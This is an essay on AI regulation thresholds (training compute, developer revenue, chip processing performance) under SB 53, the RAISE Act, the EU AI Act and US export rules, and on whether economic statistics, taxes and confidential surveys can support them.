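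*California SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a short report when releasing it. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

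US export controls count chips instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that give companies from China and certain other countries access to a significant volume of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) reports a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

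| Rule | What it counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Training operations | 10²⁵ |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, frontier models | Training operations | 10²⁶ |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, large developers | Yearly revenue, with affiliates | $500 million |
| US export rule | Processing performance available to companies from restricted countries | 12 million |

These thresholds can be roughly compared in chip-hours and dollars. Suppose an H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁵ operations then takes 6.9 million chip-hours and costs $14 million, and a run of 10²⁶ costs $139 million. The 760 chips in the export rule would take just over a year to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

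### Could statistics supply these numbers?

**Training operations.** Statisticians record what a company spends in a year, while these laws apply to the computing used for one model. The total under SB 53 includes the original training run and later modifications, but apparently not earlier experiments, which the national accounts should include in investment. If a lab spent $1 billion on research computing, the shares Denain and Wu found suggest its final runs together cost about $100 million to $230 million. A statistician could not tell from that range whether any of the runs reached 10²⁶ operations.

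Annual statistics also arrive too late. EU developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. They must include an estimate of the computing and explain how they made it. A survey of last year's spending could easily describe a model that most customers had already stopped using.

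A company's own records would be more useful for checking its estimate. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include a method based on hardware and another based on the model's architecture. A hardware estimate is typically the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. If a lab ran 10,000 H100s for 60 days at the speed assumed above, it performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the run would have used about 20 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. An inspector could compare that with the lab's electricity bill, but a discrepancy of this size would be too small to detect in national electricity figures.

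Regulators can read a company's revenue directly from its accounts, and the figure is the same whether the company capitalises or expenses its training costs. But revenue can be low when spending is high. Zhipu spent about $470 million on research in 2025, while its revenue was about $108 million at the exchange rate in its latest results. Neither law would have classed it as a large developer on its own revenue, even if it had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Research spending would be a better measure of a developer's scale, but a company could lower its published figure by capitalising part of the cost.

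Trade statistics classify customers by the country where they are based, while the American export rule for chips depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre. Malaysia would record a sale of computing services to Singapore, but the American rule would treat the customer as Chinese. Data centres and chip exporters therefore have to investigate who owns their customers. The threshold also applies across linked data centres, so a company cannot avoid it by dividing the chips between two connected buildings.

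### Why do fixed thresholds go out of date?

New York originally planned to combine a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with computing costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A cost threshold is appealing because companies already record their costs. But according to the estimate that Korinek and McKelvey use, the amount of computing needed for a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year. If computing prices stay the same, a capability that costs $100 million to train today will cost $33 million next year and $11 million the year after. If computing also gets cheaper at the rate they found for 2024, it will cost about $7 million after two years. A $100 million threshold would therefore cover the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, but not those who reproduced it two years later.

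The amended act dropped this test for large developers and adopted California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Revenue does not fall when training becomes cheaper, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a particular model is.

A threshold set in operations has much the same weakness as one set in dollars. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below California's threshold. Counting operations instead of dollars removes only the effect of changes in the price of computing.

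Fixed thresholds can also cover too many developers. The amount of AI computing done in the United States roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that growth rate, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about two years, even without getting any closer to the leaders. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

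These problems call for opposite changes to the threshold. A regulator should raise it as spending grows to follow only the few most advanced developers, but lower it as methods improve to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability. The EU act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as example reasons, but does not specify whether to raise or lower them. California's legislature chose to follow the frontier and avoid burdening smaller companies. It acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might later pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

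Lowering a compute threshold to keep covering the same capability soon becomes impractical. If California cut its threshold by two-thirds every year, it would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations after four years. A run of that size costs $1.7 million at the rent assumed above, and far more organisations could probably afford one than a regulator could examine. Compute thresholds are therefore better suited to giving regulators early notice of new capabilities than to controlling existing ones.

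Economic statistics could be most useful in revising the thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. A good price index for computing would show how many developers could soon afford 10²⁶ operations, and a regular estimate of algorithmic progress would show what they could train with that much computing. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue meets both criteria well. Developers can also plan the size of a training run, but outsiders would find that size hard to verify.

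### What could national totals reveal?

National totals can show how much computing power a country has. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI data centres were equivalent to 10.7 million H100 chips in 2025, up from 1.1 million in 2023. Governments could use such figures to plan electricity supply or to judge how much a foreign country's capacity had grown under export controls.

Totals could also reveal gaps worth investigating. Suppose a country's chips could supply computing worth 100 a year, while its developers report using 45 for research and its AI services account for another 40. The remaining 15 might consist of idle chips, military work, internal use by companies or unreported training. The totals cannot show which, but the government would have good reason to find out if the gap grew from 15 to 40 in a year.

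A national total could not identify a dangerous training run. The division of American computing between research and inference is uncertain, and a change of 10 percentage points would move $22 billion from one to the other, enough for about 160 runs of 10²⁶ operations. Even an exact figure would not show what a model was for, because the same number of operations could train a translation program or a model that finds weaknesses in computer systems.

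### Taxes and interest rates

Korinek and McKelvey want governments to measure AI capacity mainly for economic policy. Rich countries rely heavily on taxes on wages, and if AI replaces workers, those taxes will raise less. They argue that a finance ministry that bases ten-year projections on ordinary statistics will put too little weight on this possibility and be unprepared to share the gains from AI, for example through a sovereign wealth fund or computing-financed payments to citizens.

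Governments would also need to know the size of the tax base before taxing AI directly. Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025 allow a rough calculation that ignores any change in companies' behaviour.

| Tax | Possible base | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent on AI computing | $219 billion | $11 billion |
| 5 percent on AI services, including free ones | $164 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 5 percent on actual AI sales | at most $72 billion | at most $3.6 billion |

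The last row uses Bontadini and colleagues' estimate of worldwide sales, so the American tax base must be smaller. The government could not collect a sales tax on free chatbots without first assigning them a price.

A tax on computing has a similar problem. In the earlier example, renting an AI rack for a year cost more than four times as much as owning one, so a tax on what companies paid would favour those that owned their chips. A windfall levy on AI labs would be even harder to design. In the example of one lab with three possible profit figures, a 20 percent levy would raise 6 if models depreciated by 50 percent a year, but 2 if they depreciated by 90 percent.

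The argument about direct taxes seems stronger than the one about wages. Payroll tax receipts already show a fall in wages soon after it happens. A measure of AI capacity would give earlier warning only if economists knew how capacity translated into lost jobs. Korinek and McKelvey accept that production figures alone cannot show whether or when AI's potential will affect the economy.

Their monetary argument concerns the natural rate of interest, the rate consistent with full employment and stable inflation. AI investment uses a growing share of electricity, capital and skilled labour, which will probably push this rate up, but ordinary statistics may show the change late. They also expect a more abrupt change if AI becomes a close substitute for workers. The price of AI services might then fall more slowly, and growth in capacity, which has barely affected GDP, could suddenly start to raise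 it. A central bank accustomed to slow growth and falling prices might react too late.

Economists raised similar concerns about the internet, and studies found that GDP did miss some of its value, but not enough to explain the slowdown in productivity. Korinek and McKelvey accept this finding and do not think errors in measuring AI distort headline figures much today. They expect AI to be different because earlier technologies still needed people to use them, which limited their effect on the economy, whereas AI may replace those people. This is a reason to start collecting data early, but the data cannot show in advance whether their prediction is right.

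### The promise of confidentiality

Companies answer statistical surveys on the promise that nobody will use their answers against them. In the United States, Title 13 of the US Code limits the Census Bureau to using their answers for statistics. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act covers data that other federal agencies collect under a similar promise, and bars agencies from using it for regulation or law enforcement without the respondent's consent. In the European Union, Regulation 223/2009 allows confidential data collected for European statistics to be used only for statistical purposes, unless the company has clearly agreed to another use.

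These rules protect the accuracy of the statistics as well as the companies. Suppose four labs each spend 100 on models, and a regulator who can see their survey answers requires a licence from any lab that spends more than 90. Each lab could then classify 11 of the 100 as routine product updates, report 89 and avoid applying for a licence. Recorded investment would fall from 400 to 356, although actual spending had not changed. The labs might not have to lie, because the boundary between research and product development is unclear.

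The same objection applies to Brookings' proposed index of AI use, which would rely on providers' billing records. Brookings wants the index to follow confidentiality rules similar to those in Title 13. A regulator could then see that law firms were using more AI, but not which provider or customer was responsible.

### Separate reports for regulators

Regulators can instead collect their own data under laws that allow them to act on it, then publish totals. California and New York have chosen this approach for safety incidents. Developers' reports are exempt from public records laws, and state officials will publish anonymised totals every year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Unlike a statistical agency, officials in both states can pass individual reports to other authorities.

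Neither law requires developers to report how much computing they used. New York's large developers must file a disclosure statement listing their names, addresses, contacts and main owners at least every two years. The state office can require other information in the statement, and Davis Wright Tremaine says the responsible department has broad power to make rules, so New York could probably add questions about training operations and spending without a new law. The European Commission already receives estimates of training operations from developers above the EU threshold, so it could publish a yearly total without collecting anything new.

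Such totals would make poor economic statistics if they covered only regulated developers. Suppose developers complete 10 runs of 2 × 10²⁵ operations and 100 runs of 5 × 10²⁴. A regulator with a threshold of 10²⁵ learns about only the 10 larger runs, which account for 29 percent of the computing. If the regulator later raises the threshold to 3 × 10²⁵, the published total falls to zero even if developers change nothing. If only a few developers are above the threshold, the regulator might also have to withhold the total to protect their secrets.

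Statisticians could solve the coverage problem by combining regulators' records with their own surveys. Confidentiality law generally allows this, because it restricts the data a statistical agency releases, not the data it receives. Statisticians might also borrow regulators' definitions. EU guidelines generally presume that a company has made a new model if it modifies an existing one using more than a third of the original's training computing, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The same threshold could separate new models from repairs in economic statistics, though it is hard to apply when only the original developer knows how much computing the first model took.

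Separate reporting seems better than opening survey answers to regulators, even though labs would have to answer some questions twice. However, if a lab told the regulator that a run took 9 × 10²⁴ operations but reported costs to the statistical agency that implied twice as many, the agency's staff might notice the discrepancy and be unable to report it. The regulator would have to find it by inspecting the lab's records.
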